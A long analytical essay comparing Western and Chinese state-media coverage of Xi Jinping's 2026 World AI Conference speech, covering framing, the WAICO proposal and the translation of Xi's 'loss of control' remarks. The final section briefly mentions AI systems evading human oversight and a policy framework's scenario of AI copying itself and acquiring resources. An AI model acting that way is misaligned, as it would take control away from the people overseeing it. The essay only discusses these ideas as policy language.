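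The best-known judgement in the broadcast came from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who called the conference a "propaganda win" for China at a time when the United States had left a gap in global leadership. Quoting only "propaganda win" omits her criticism of Washington. Sacks had been in Shanghai, and her own account in the DigiChina forum has a different emphasis. She wrote about robot joints, whether AI agents should have legal status, and an elderly woman playfully raising her fists at a humanoid robot in a shopping mall, a scene she offered as a counterpoint to the story of a US–China battle for AI supremacy. Her account is consistent with what she told NPR in a four-minute conversation about American policy, but it covers more of the conference.

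In DW's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) conceded that Xi had not openly referred to the United States but called the challenge to US dominance "unmistakable". The article also covers the narrowing gap between the two countries' models, open source, WAICO and whether American export controls have worked. On the controls, it includes the views of two analysts, who were assessing the contest between the two countries rather than the speech. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research thought the controls had partly succeeded because they made it harder for China to produce chips cheaply and in quantity, although many advanced chips still arrived through the grey market. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought the strategy had failed at many levels and had hurt American companies.

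The table applies Entman's four questions to these reports. It does not cover The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian, the BBC, CNN or The Economist.

| Report | Problem | Cause | Judgement of Xi's proposal | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Chen and colleagues) | Who sets the rules for AI | American influence and export controls | A bid to lead, in tension with Beijing's own possible curbs | Only Xi's proposals |
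| Bloomberg (Anderson and Gan) | Who controls a technology that could transform economies | Both governments | Large ambitions, little money | No answer |
| AFP (The Jakarta Post) | How to govern AI as armies and hackers adopt it | US and EU import limits, as background | None | Only Xi's proposals |
| Semafor | American dominance and unequal access | The United States | China's strengths could give its companies an advantage | Countries take up open models |
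| NPR (Ruwitch) | The world lacks safeguards for AI | American disengagement | A "propaganda win" | The US should help to set standards |
| DW, 21 July (Zheng) | Which country's technology the Global South will adopt | US export controls and closed models | An "unmistakable" challenge | No answer |
| bne IntelliNews | Washington's hold on the rules | American leadership and export controls | A "direct blow" to Washington | Only Xi's proposals |

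Only NPR gave a remedy of its own, quoting Lee Tiedrich, an AI policy expert at Duke University, who warned that if the United States did not invest in standards for testing AI, "somebody else is going to do it". The remedy was addressed to Americans, so the story became about what the United States had failed to do, although the speech was about the Global South.

### The case for calling it a bid for leadership

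A reporter who repeated only what Xi said would have served readers badly. Diplomatic speeches often criticise without naming the target, and a government could avoid scrutiny altogether if journalists never supplied the names. Xi's text also makes more of a claim to leadership than his modest tone suggests. He called WAICO "a major move by China" to answer the Global South and "unite the international community". Because China proposed and hosts the organisation, trying to unite other countries in it amounts to asking for a leading role.

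WAICO itself is stronger evidence of a bid for leadership than anything in the speech, because governments usually found international organisations deliberately. Schaefer wrote in the DigiChina forum that WAICO "represents China's bid to compete with the US on global AI governance". She also saw it as a way to get developing countries to depend on Chinese technology. She considered it a rival to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI rather than to Pax Silica, and this reading fits the dates better. She was unsure that the bid would succeed, since China's earlier organisations for governing technology had not done particularly well.

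Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, used the history of WAIC and China's AI policy to argue that Xi was seeking global leadership. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and WAIC began the following year. The conference produced a declaration on AI governance in 2024, then a thirteen-point global action plan and the proposal for WAICO in 2025. Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had attended in earlier years, but Thome found no comparable Western figure at the 2026 conference.

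This is good evidence that China wants a bigger part in deciding how the world governs AI. It supports Reuters' "leader" and NPR's "play for leadership", as long as readers understand that these are the journalists' conclusions. "Challenging the United States" goes further. It is plausible, given the export controls and Xi's remark about a solo performance, but a country can seek influence in places that Washington has neglected without trying to defeat it. Bloomberg's "ambitions to dominate" has the least support. As for a new set of rules, The Next Web pointed out that WAICO's stated purpose is to build capacity, not to regulate, and while training officials in Laos may well win China friends, it does not put Beijing in charge of writing the rules.

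### A story that was ready before the speech

On 16 July, NBC News published an article headlined "Xi seeks to turn China's AI boom into global influence at Shanghai conference". CSET's *Xi seeks to turn China's AI boom into global influence* (2026), a notice from the Georgetown University research centre whose analyst Sam Bresnick contributed to the article, gives the date and a short summary. NBC examined how China was using the conference to promote AI as "a global public good" and to present itself as a reliable partner. The idea of AI as a public good had therefore already appeared in coverage of the conference, which may help explain why it also appeared in accounts of the speech, where Xi applied the phrase to something else.

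NBC's article was most likely a preview, but its date alone does not prove this, because Xi spoke on the morning of 17 July in Shanghai, when it was still the evening of 16 July in New York.

Coverage from the previous year is firmer evidence that the frame predated the speech. When Li Qiang proposed a global AI body at WAIC in July 2025, Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* described China as "positioning itself as an alternative to the U.S." and noted that Li "did not name the United States". A year later, Chen and colleagues wrote that Xi was "positioning Beijing as an alternative to Washington" and that he "avoided naming Washington". Bloomberg Law's *China Vies to Unseat US in Fight for $4.8 Trillion AI Market* (2025) also treated the 2025 conference as a fight over who sets the rules. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, published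 an essay that interpreted the WAICO proposal as a signal that China intends to shape the institutions that govern AI.

Reporters therefore had most of their story before Xi spoke. The similar wording of their reports could mean that they were lazy or that Chinese policy had not changed, and we can't tell which from the wording alone. Li and Xi made much the same argument, so similar reports were to be expected. But relying on a ready-made story can lead to mistakes in the details. A reporter who already knows that China is promoting its open models may assume that Xi means those models when he says "public goods".

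Headlines at NPR and DW also changed after the speech. On 17 July, NPR and member stations such as Michigan Public ran AP's early headline about a "step up of global effort in AI". Three days later, NPR's own headline was "China makes a play for leadership". DW's headlines went from "China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation" on 17 July to "China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence" on 21 July.

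The change was smaller than the headlines suggest. AP's headline already mentioned American curbs, and Vaid's summary line under DW's first headline mentioned China's plan "to challenge US dominance in the sector". The later pieces also had different writers, and while news on the day is mostly about what a leader said, a report three or four days later has to explain why it matters. In the meantime, Kimi K3 had, in Sacks's words, "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers", and Zheng cited the model as evidence that the gap was closing. Reuters, Semafor and bne IntelliNews already had leadership or a challenge to the United States in their headlines on the first day.

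## How Chinese state media presented the speech

Xinhua's first report, *Xi delivers keynote speech at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), which People's Daily Online posted at 10:17 am, is a single sentence saying only that Xi had given the speech. Reuters explained what the speech meant that afternoon. In the 23 hours after Xinhua's report, state media gave a fuller account in a series of texts that mostly repeat Xi's words and then report that other people agreed with him.

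### From one sentence to a full account

| Time in China | Text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July, 10:17 am | Xinhua's bulletin | The fact that Xi had spoken |
| By 11:47 am | Xinhua's "four observations" summary | His argument in outline |
| 4:09 pm | The Foreign Ministry's summary | WAICO, the pledges, applause and foreign leaders' approval |
| 5:37 pm | Xinhua's report on WAICO | Remarks by Guterres and Kazakhstan's president, and figures on the Chinese AI industry |
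| About 5:40 pm | The official English text | The whole speech, including the symphony line |
| 18 July, 12:12 am | Global Times' reaction article | Praise from academics and companies |
| 9:07 am | Xinhua's long report | A download count for China's open-source models |

The "four observations" summary includes Xi's call for open source, his objection to "overstretching" national security and his warning about injustice to the Global South. It leaves out WAICO, the pledges and the line about a solo performance. Chinese outlets republished Xinhua's text, much as Western outlets republished AP's. Global Times, a nationalist daily owned by People's Daily, posted it at 12:27 pm, and Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran the same copy. Unlike many AP subscribers, both papers kept the original headline, apart from capitalization.

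All the longer texts include Xi's complaint about national security: Xinhua's summary, the ministry's account, Global Times' article and Xinhua's long report. None of them explains which country he had in mind. Readers who knew about American export controls could work it out, but others would probably take the remark as a general principle. State media, like Xi, left out the cause, one of Entman's four elements, while AP's reporters supplied one.

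People's Daily Online carried Xinhua's long report, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), on Saturday morning. Between quotations from Xi, the report includes Xinhua's own material, such as the claim that China's open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times. It gives that figure as background and does not attribute it to Xi, which makes it more careful than Reuters' coverage about who was speaking.

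State media were less careful about the new organisation, WAICO. Xinhua headlined its Friday evening report "Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization", although only 29 governments had signed, leaving out more than 160 UN members. Whether WAICO is the first also depends on the definition, because governments have worked together in the Global Partnership on AI since 2020, though it has no founding treaty. Xinhua also wrote that WAICO was "widely considered" a step towards fair governance, without naming anyone who held that view.

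State media, like Reuters, had prepared much of their coverage before the speech. People's Daily Online posted Xinhua's account of the WAICO signing at 9:09 am, an hour before the first bulletin. It had posted an article called "Xi steers and advances AI development" the previous day.

### How agreement became the news

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a readout, an official summary that gives the government's own account of the event. It covers the speech at length, then gives one paragraph to the other four speakers: the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres. It quotes none of them individually. The ministry wrote that they had "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi", then summarised their views jointly, in phrases very like Xi's own.

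This groups together people in quite different positions. Kazakhstan and Cambodia had signed the WAICO agreement. Thailand had not, and was not among the eight countries that joined at the end of July. According to the readout, its prime minister nevertheless offered warm congratulations on the signing and hoped that WAICO would play an important role. He may well have done so, since congratulating the host commits Thailand to little. But Thailand's decision not to sign, which the ministry did not mention, is better evidence of its position.

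Guterres expressed approval, but it was narrower than some Chinese reports implied. Xinhua quoted him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needed a say. Xinhua presented these remarks as support for China, but they were also a warning to any country that leads in AI, including China.

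By 23 July the reported endorsement had grown. Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026) said that Guterres "fully" agreed with Xi's proposals, but did not quote him directly. It also attributed approval to "the international community", "many observers" and "many countries", but named no individuals other than Xi and Guterres.

Xinhua also repeated Xi's line about a solo performance and a symphony there, presenting it as its own view without quotation marks or attribution. Semafor had done roughly the reverse by presenting a reporter's interpretation as a vow by Xi.

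Several other features of the coverage suggest wide support:

- *Photographs.* Global Times illustrated Xinhua's morning summary with five pictures. Three show Xi speaking, one shows him with the visiting leaders and heads of delegation, and one shows the banquet that he and his wife, Peng Liyuan, gave the night before.
- *Lists of organisations.* The ministry, Xinhua, Global Times and CCTV all named the six groupings that are to get AI cooperation centres, in the same order. A long list of regional bodies looks like a list of supporters, but China was offering these groupings something, and none of the reports quotes a reply from any of them.
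- *The United Nations.* The reports repeat Xi's call to recognise the UN's important role. Global Times added, citing Xinhua, that WAICO would uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, so readers would be less likely to see it as a rival to the UN.

Chinese state media covered Xi's other meetings in separate stories. Global Times' *Head-of-state diplomacy shines at WAIC* (2026) describes his talks that Friday with the Thai and Cambodian prime ministers and with Guterres. It presents the conference as a diplomatic occasion as much as a technology show. According to Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media and political language, a Western newspaper would probably run one report on a summit, while People's Daily publishes a separate article for each of Xi's diplomatic exchanges because the coverage itself signals his power. The number of articles therefore reflects Xi's rank more than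 the amount of news.

At the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked the ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, whether he could "offer more information". Lin replied by going through what Xi had said that morning, although the speech was already online in full.

### Who did the praising

Reaction articles began on the night of the speech and continued for about a week. Most of them appeared in English and quoted foreigners.

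Xinhua's *Experts hail world AI conference as key platform for inclusive global cooperation* (2026) is typical in putting the praise in the headline. In *World AI Conference*, written for CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, Wu (2026) reported that participants welcomed WAICO and hoped it would deepen cooperation. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) featured more foreign experts. For *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, in Global Times, Feng and Zhang (2026) interviewed a senior UN official and a technology specialist from Uzbekistan, who described what China offered developing countries as more "accessible, affordable and applicable". The Uzbek specialist is one of the few people in these articles from the kind of country the speech was about.

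Three of the reports are connected to the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, so they aren't independent signs of support. Fudan hosted one of the forums that Wu covered, and the centre republished Wu's report. The centre's secretary-general, Yao Xu, appeared on CCTV the day after the speech. CCTV Finance's *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026) is based on an interview with Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, who also co-chairs the centre's international advisory board. These ties don't make anyone's opinion insincere.

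Foreign writers also contributed opinion pieces. The Karachi columnist Hasan Muhammad (2026) wrote in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, published on the state-run site China Economic Net, that "the era of unilateral governance" was giving way to something more representative. The editors noted that these were his own views. His country, Pakistan, is a founding signatory of WAICO.

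In *Beyond competition* (2026), Global Times asked three experts what the conference offered the world, beginning with Josef Gregory Mahoney, an American professor who teaches in Shanghai. The article's subtitle, "How China leads new paradigm for global AI governance", is close to Reuters' headline about China as "leader of new global AI order", so Reuters' wording need not reflect Western suspicion. The headline of another Global Times piece, *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), includes "the world looks to China for solutions". In People's Daily Online's *World AI Conference sends new signals on China's AI development* (2026), Lu Chuanying wrote that China was moving from taking part in international rule-making to "supplying public goods".

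Reuters and Global Times agreed that China wanted to lead, or was already leading. Reuters described Xi as bidding for leadership at America's expense, while Global Times described other countries as glad to accept China's leadership.

### The Global Times article of 18 July

*China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) was the most detailed of the early reaction articles. It opened with the symphony line and reported that Xi's remarks had "received positive responses from domestic and foreign enterprises and experts". It then summarised the speech and quoted four people on the speech, the exhibition and Chinese AI.

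| Who | Position | Interest | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song Yang | Economics professor at Renmin University of China | Works for a state university | The speech brings new opportunities, especially for developing countries |
| Luigi Gambardella | President of ChinaEU, an association in Brussels | Promotes digital business between China and Europe | AI should be a bridge between countries, not "a new dividing line" |
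| Xu Li | Chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, an AI company in Shanghai | Wants to sell more abroad, and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019 | The speech "deeply inspired" him |
| An unnamed representative | The German carmaker BMW | BMW uses the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, and China is a major market for its cars | The robots are new to him, and the models improve quickly and are good value |

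None of the four disagrees with the speech, and each has a professional or commercial reason to stay on good terms with China. The article names their employers but does not discuss these interests. Ma and Zhang do not mention that SenseTime is on the American blacklist, which would help readers understand why its head might welcome a speech against the misuse of national security.

The claim about "foreign enterprises and experts" is based on remarks by two people. The BMW representative talked about products, and his quoted remarks don't refer to the speech. That leaves Gambardella, who praised "China's commitment to openness and cooperation" and said that no country could develop and govern AI alone. Ma and Zhang also wrote that many countries in the Global South had responded well to China's efforts, but none of the four people they quoted is from any of those countries. The WAICO signatures,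 which they mentioned next, are much better evidence of this than the quotations.

Renmin University reposted the Global Times article on its English website on 22 July. Global Times had also distributed it through PR Newswire, a paid press release service, about ten and a half hours after first publishing it. It used the service for other articles on the conference too. The Australian Associated Press, which had adapted AP's report on the speech, carried the piece about the world looking to China on its website as a press release. Global Times' article on head-of-state diplomacy appeared on the Indonesian news site Tirto. As late as 31 July, the website of a local newspaper in Taos, New Mexico, carried *AI Development* (2026), a release from the website China Diplomacy in a series called "Xi Inspires". These pages were labelled as PR Newswire material, but readers could still take an article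 on an Australian or New Mexican news site as a sign of local interest in the speech.

### The Economist's "trap" and the reply

Ma and Zhang wrote that some Western media kept "smearing" China's progress. The only critic they named was The Economist, which they said had called China's open-source AI a "trap" and considered embracing China "risky".

The Economist's column, *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, came out before Xi spoke, so it was about China's general policy. It begins with the reasons to want Chinese models. The Trump administration had recently revoked access to some powerful American tools, and people in Europe and other democracies were looking for a way to avoid depending on the United States. The columnist then gave several reasons for caution:

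1. *Political control.* Chinese AI companies must uphold "core socialist values", and regulators test their models with sensitive questions. American researchers asked an AI-enabled doll exported from China about Taiwan, and it replied that the island was an inalienable part of China.
2. *Self-interest.* Openness is a sensible strategy for companies that are behind. Cheap models that customers can run themselves attract people who might otherwise pay for better American ones. They also help Beijing spread AI through its own economy.
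3. *Dependence.* Party leaders hope that low prices will tie foreign users to Chinese digital infrastructure, and China has used its industrial strength to dominate markets before.
4. *Openness may not last.* In April, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Reuters later reported that regulators had discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models.

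If openness ever conflicted with security or political power, the columnist concluded, China's leaders would "choose control in an instant".

In Global Times' reply, Song Yang said that China's AI development had consistently followed "a people-centered approach and AI for good" and had built up extensive experience that others could copy. The article then discussed a new device for weather warnings.

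Song's reply does not answer The Economist's argument. The Economist had questioned China's motives and the reliability of its promises, and Song restated the motives. Ma and Zhang presented the reply as "debunking", but it did not address censorship, Manus, dependence or the possible limits on access. They also misleadingly shortened The Economist's description of China as "a risky hedge against a domineering America" to "risky", so Global Times readers could not tell that the column criticised Washington too.

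A better reply would have been that anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can go on using it, whatever Beijing decides later. A commenter on a forum that reposted the column made this point, arguing that open models are the one arrangement in which nobody controls access. Users can also retrain such a model, which weakens the objection about censorship, though many customers lack the skill or money to do so. The idea that openness suits companies that are behind became less convincing when Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights even though the model had nearly caught up with the best American ones. Global Times used this example later, on 13 August, when *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) pointed out that anyone could download K3. The article also described K3 as a member of the "China team", which fits poorly with its theme of sharing.

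These objections weaken The Economist's fourth reason the least. A downloaded model keeps working but goes out of date, and a company whose products depend on Chinese models will want the next version. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* noted that limits on access would raise costs for American businesses and undermine Beijing's offer to poorer countries. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati thought it unclear whether officials were worried about dangerous AI or about losing know-how. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) later repeated its doubt more mildly, writing that Chinese open models "may not be entirely dependable for long".

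Calling the models a "trap" is still too strong, because users can keep them. The serious risk, which Global Times did not mention, is that China will stop supplying new ones.

### Rivalry in the same media

State-linked outlets also wrote openly about competition with the United States, sometimes in the same week as the articles about harmony.

The best example is a commentary by the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian (2026), which Reuters quoted about building "another order". It begins with the motto 兼济以自强, "benefit others in order to strengthen yourself", which the writer had heard in conversations with people in ministries, research institutes and large internet companies. The motto plays on the philosopher Mencius's saying that a person should cultivate himself when obscure and benefit all under heaven when successful.

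This is close to The Economist's second argument, that China's generosity served its own interests. Yuyuan Tantian apparently agreed and saw nothing wrong with it. A policy can help both sides, but the motto makes it harder to accept Global Times' view that the suspicion was a groundless smear.

The English reaction articles showed foreigners endorsing China's proposals, while Yuyuan Tantian presented them as rivals shocked by what they saw in China. It described Americans in the AI industry who visit Chinese laboratories, go home and write long posts beginning "I just returned from China". It said the trips overturn what these people had believed for years.

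The phrase "AI Iron Curtain" dates from June, a month before the conference. Tian (2026) reported on a People's Daily commentary that used it in the South China Morning Post article *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. The commentary warned against dividing AI into rival spheres of influence and accused "some people" in the United States of trying to "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" the technology, citing investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. But its main argument was that AI should become a "new frontier" for cooperation between China and the United States, following Trump's visit in May. Quoting only the iron curtain phrase makes the commentary sound more hostile than it was. Semafor used a similar image but wrote that both countries were putting up a "silicon curtain".

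The harshest article, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), appeared in English in Science and Technology Daily the day after Xi's speech. It responded to Brian Mast, the chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". It also objected to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that being overtaken by China was the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and job losses.

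Science and Technology Daily then made the opposite accusation, that Washington was speeding up the "militarization" of advanced AI. Its evidence included a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. Although Global Times, another state newspaper, had dismissed one British publication as a source of smears, Science and Technology Daily relied on a second for its case against the United States. The article also shows that Xi did not need to mention Washington in his speech, because others were making the accusation for him.

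Other commentaries combined the two themes. A Chinese commentator translated in East View Press' *AI for Good* called for cooperation with Washington and dismissed the "China AI Threat" as a new version of an old story. As evidence, the writer cited an American journalist's report that the group Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run a campaign with social media influencers. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises Chinese commentary that describes "two divergent paths", an open one led by China and one led by the United States that relies on export controls. Much Western coverage also divided the two countries this way, but praised the United States and criticised China.

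### English, Chinese and business outlets

English and Chinese coverage differed most clearly in their choice of experts. The evening after the speech, CCTV broadcast *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) on its current affairs programme *Topics in Focus*. The narrator said the speech had produced "strong responses both domestically and internationally", but no foreigner spoke on the programme. It interviewed Yao Xu of Fudan University, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an official of the state planning commission, and Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a government-run research academy.

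Xue told viewers that many people in Europe and the United States described China and the United States as direct competitors in AI, and that Xi's speech had made it "very clear" that China's aims were good and inclusive. He described the foreign coverage accurately, but a country can have good aims and still be competing, so his answer doesn't settle whether the foreign reports were wrong.

The tone of state media coverage depended more on the type of text than on its language. News about Xi stayed close to his words, while commentators were freer to attack. *Topics in Focus*, which was in Chinese, mostly explained the speech, and the hostile "supervillain" article was in English. The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026), published in Malaysia in April, describes a large network of accounts that diplomats, state media and influencers run for foreign audiences,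 often posting material that mocks the United States.

| Text | Language | Outside voices | How it treats the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua's long report, 18 July | English | The four other speakers, summarised jointly | Does not name it |
| *Topics in Focus*, 18 July | Chinese | Chinese scholars and an official | Attributes talk of competition to Europe and the US |
| Yuyuan Tantian, 16 July | Chinese | Unnamed insiders and American visitors | A competitor that China has surprised |
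| Science and Technology Daily, 18 July | English | American politicians, whom the writers rebut | The main culprit |
| Yicai, 17 July | English | None | Does not name it |
| South China Morning Post, June | English | The People's Daily commentary | One of two governments that disagree |

The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the speech more plainly than the big state newspapers. Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) is a few sentences long and leads with the opportunities and governance challenges that Xi saw in AI, then turns to his questions about thinking machines. It doesn't mention applause, foreign praise, partner organisations or any complaint about national security. But this approach was hardly independent, since Yicai credited Xinhua for the text and belongs to a state-owned media group in Shanghai. Yicai did more of its own reporting on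 companies, as in Lv's article on the release of Kimi K3.

The South China Morning Post was more detached. Its headline on Tian's article calls People's Daily the Party's "mouthpiece", which identifies the commentary as the Party's view. Tian presented the commentary as part of Beijing's "long-running criticism" of American technology policy and noted that the two governments had described their planned AI dialogue differently. The newspaper has its own interest in AI because its owner, Alibaba, develops Qwen.

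Guancha, a Shanghai news and opinion site, had much sharper coverage than Yicai, though it isn't a state newspaper. The introduction to its August interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes alarm in American political and technology circles as "something close to panic" and traces a "campaign to hem in" Chinese technology back to Trump's first term.

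## What the speech said about losing control of AI, and who reported it

Most Western and Chinese coverage was about which country would lead in AI, but Xi also spoke about whether people can keep control of the technology. In his second observation, he said AI should stay "always under human control", and near the end of the speech he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Several newsrooms quoted the remark about human control. Far fewer mentioned the one about loss of control, although specialists found it more surprising.

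### The Chinese text and the official English

The phrases 失控 ("loss of control") and "under human control" come from two separate sentences in the speech. Both sentences are in the Chinese text that the overseas edition of People's Daily printed, Xi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), and in the official English version. The official translators therefore did not soften the first phrase into the second, although someone who reads only the second observation could conclude that they did. The last row of the table comes from the end of the speech, and the others come from the second observation.

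| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 各类内生和衍生风险 | "various types of inherent and secondary risks" | All kinds of risks that arise within AI or derive from it |
| 推动构建……应急响应体系 | "put in place … emergency response systems" | Promote the building of emergency response systems |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | Firmly establish a minimum level of safety |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | The same |
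| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control |

The official English translation conveys Xi's worry about loss of control and keeps the key term, but it loses his point that the worry should grow as AI develops faster. Xi used a Chinese construction that means "the more … the more". He said that the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must hold it to good purposes, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards. The official English mentions AI's "staggering speed" only as background and says the safeguards need "constant" refinement.

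The middle part of that sentence matters for predicting Chinese regulation. The Chinese word 尺度 means a measure or degree, so Xi was asking governments to get the amount of regulation right, which could mean less or more. The official English translation, "precise and effective", sounds more like a call for strong oversight.

The English translation is also firmer than the Chinese on laws and warning systems. Xi asked countries to "promote the building of" these, and the translators wrote "put in place".

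A bigger difficulty is the word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), an episode of a podcast about China, calls this an "untranslatable problem". Xi used the word five times in the second observation, to refer to both AI safety and national security. The official translators chose "secure" or "security" throughout, so a reporter searching the English version of that paragraph for "safety" would not have found the word.

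Early in the speech, Xi asked how to guarantee 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions. The word can be translated as either "safety" or "security". Sinocism has "how is safety to be guaranteed?", while the official version has "How to ensure security".

可控 ("controllable") is nearly as ambiguous. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati noted that it has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Secure and controllable" is therefore weak evidence that Xi was thinking of AI systems escaping their developers' control. 失控 ("loss of control") is better evidence, though he did not explain the term.

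### Risks from inside and outside the system

The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is the weakest part of the official translation. 内生 means "arising from within", and 衍生 means "derived". "Secondary" can also mean "less important", a meaning 衍生 does not have.

Xi gave no examples of either kind. The conference's Chair's Statement, which People's Daily printed beside the speech, uses the same two words about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It asks developers to improve agents' 内生 safety and to deal with risks 衍生 from their application. In the statement, 内生 refers to the system itself and 衍生 to what happens when people use it.

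This supports Kristy Loke's interpretation in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, translated the pair as "internal" and "external" and thought they overlapped with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, while misuse is a person using a working system to do harm. The overlap is only partial, because a system can have internal faults, such as a security hole or a tendency to produce false statements, without having goals of its own. Arcesati more cautiously called the distinction "one cue" that Xi might be concerned about safety flaws in the design of models.

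### How new the wording was

Xi had talked about AI safety before. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Arcesati wrote that he raised loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026, but was talking about future technologies in general. She knew of no earlier case of him applying the term to AI specifically.

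Chinese officials had already done so. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 at length. The framework has a section on preventing loss of control and contains the clause about keeping AI "always under human control", in the same Chinese words Xi used seven months after the glossary came out. Xi or his speechwriters were very likely borrowing established policy language.

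Xi left out the same section's recommendation of "value alignment" and its mention of risks that could threaten the survival of humanity. He also left out the framework's description, elsewhere, of a future AI that copies itself, acquires resources and competes with people for control. He did ask for humanity's common values to shape the values of AI, which sounds like alignment, but he said it in his third observation, about protecting the world's cultures.

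The glossary also shows how broad 失控 can be. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote it, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing and proposed that an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people can no longer effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half is close to what Western researchers call misalignment. But Li also listed cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In those cases the AI may be obeying its user, and people have lost control of dangerous knowledge rather than of the AI.

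### Who reported it

The table compares what official texts and news reports said about losing control of AI, and shows whether they included the complaint about national security from the same paragraph of the speech.

| Text | Human control | Loss of control | National security complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official English speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xinhua's morning summary | One clause | No | Yes |
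| Foreign Ministry's summary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reuters (Chen and colleagues) | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, with an addition | No |
| AP (Ng and Chan) | No | No | Quoted |
| AFP (The Jakarta Post) | Quoted | No | Quoted |
| DW, 17 July (Vaid) | Quoted | No | Quoted |
| DW, 21 July (Zheng) | No | No | A short phrase |
| Nikkei Asia | No | No | Paraphrased |
| Semafor | No | No | No |

Of the seven news reports from outside China, only the one from Reuters mentioned loss of control, while five included the complaint about national security. The complaint fits a story about rivalry with the United States much better than the warning about control does, since the warning applies to Chinese AI as much as to American AI.

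AP and Reuters each reported a different part of the second observation. Ng and Chan of AP quoted the complaint in full but did not mention that Xi had talked about risk. Chen and colleagues at Reuters reported Xi's calls for human control, early warning and emergency response but left out the complaint. The paragraph would therefore seem to be about American restrictions to an AP reader and about dangerous technology to a Reuters reader.

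Chen and colleagues at Reuters called these Xi's "clearest remarks to date on AI safety", a description most specialists would accept. They also wrote that he had warned of "autonomous AI systems that could evade human oversight and control", but the speech does not mention autonomous systems or evasion. The phrase is a reasonable explanation of what "loss of control" usually means, and it resembles the scenario in the Chinese framework. But Reuters attributed it to Xi, which makes him sound much closer to Western AI safety researchers than his text does.

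AFP gave the subject more prominence than most. The Jakarta Post's copy of the AFP report puts the quotation under the subheading "Under human control" and marks where AFP cut words from it. The missing words include a call to "prevent abuses and malicious use". In DW, Vaid used the same quotation with the same cut. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, made the cut without marking it in *No single country should dominate AI* (2026).

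RTHK posted its report at 11:09 am, more than six hours before Xinhua published the full speech in English. RTHK's quotation is nearly identical to the official wording and to AFP's, so at least part of an official English version was probably circulating that morning. AP's journalists, who used their own translations, may not have had it.

Nikkei Asia's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026) said only that AI "offers both opportunities and risks". Semafor and Zheng did not mention the safety passage. NPR's website used AP's text, and Ruwitch's radio report covered the dangers of AI without quoting Xi on them.

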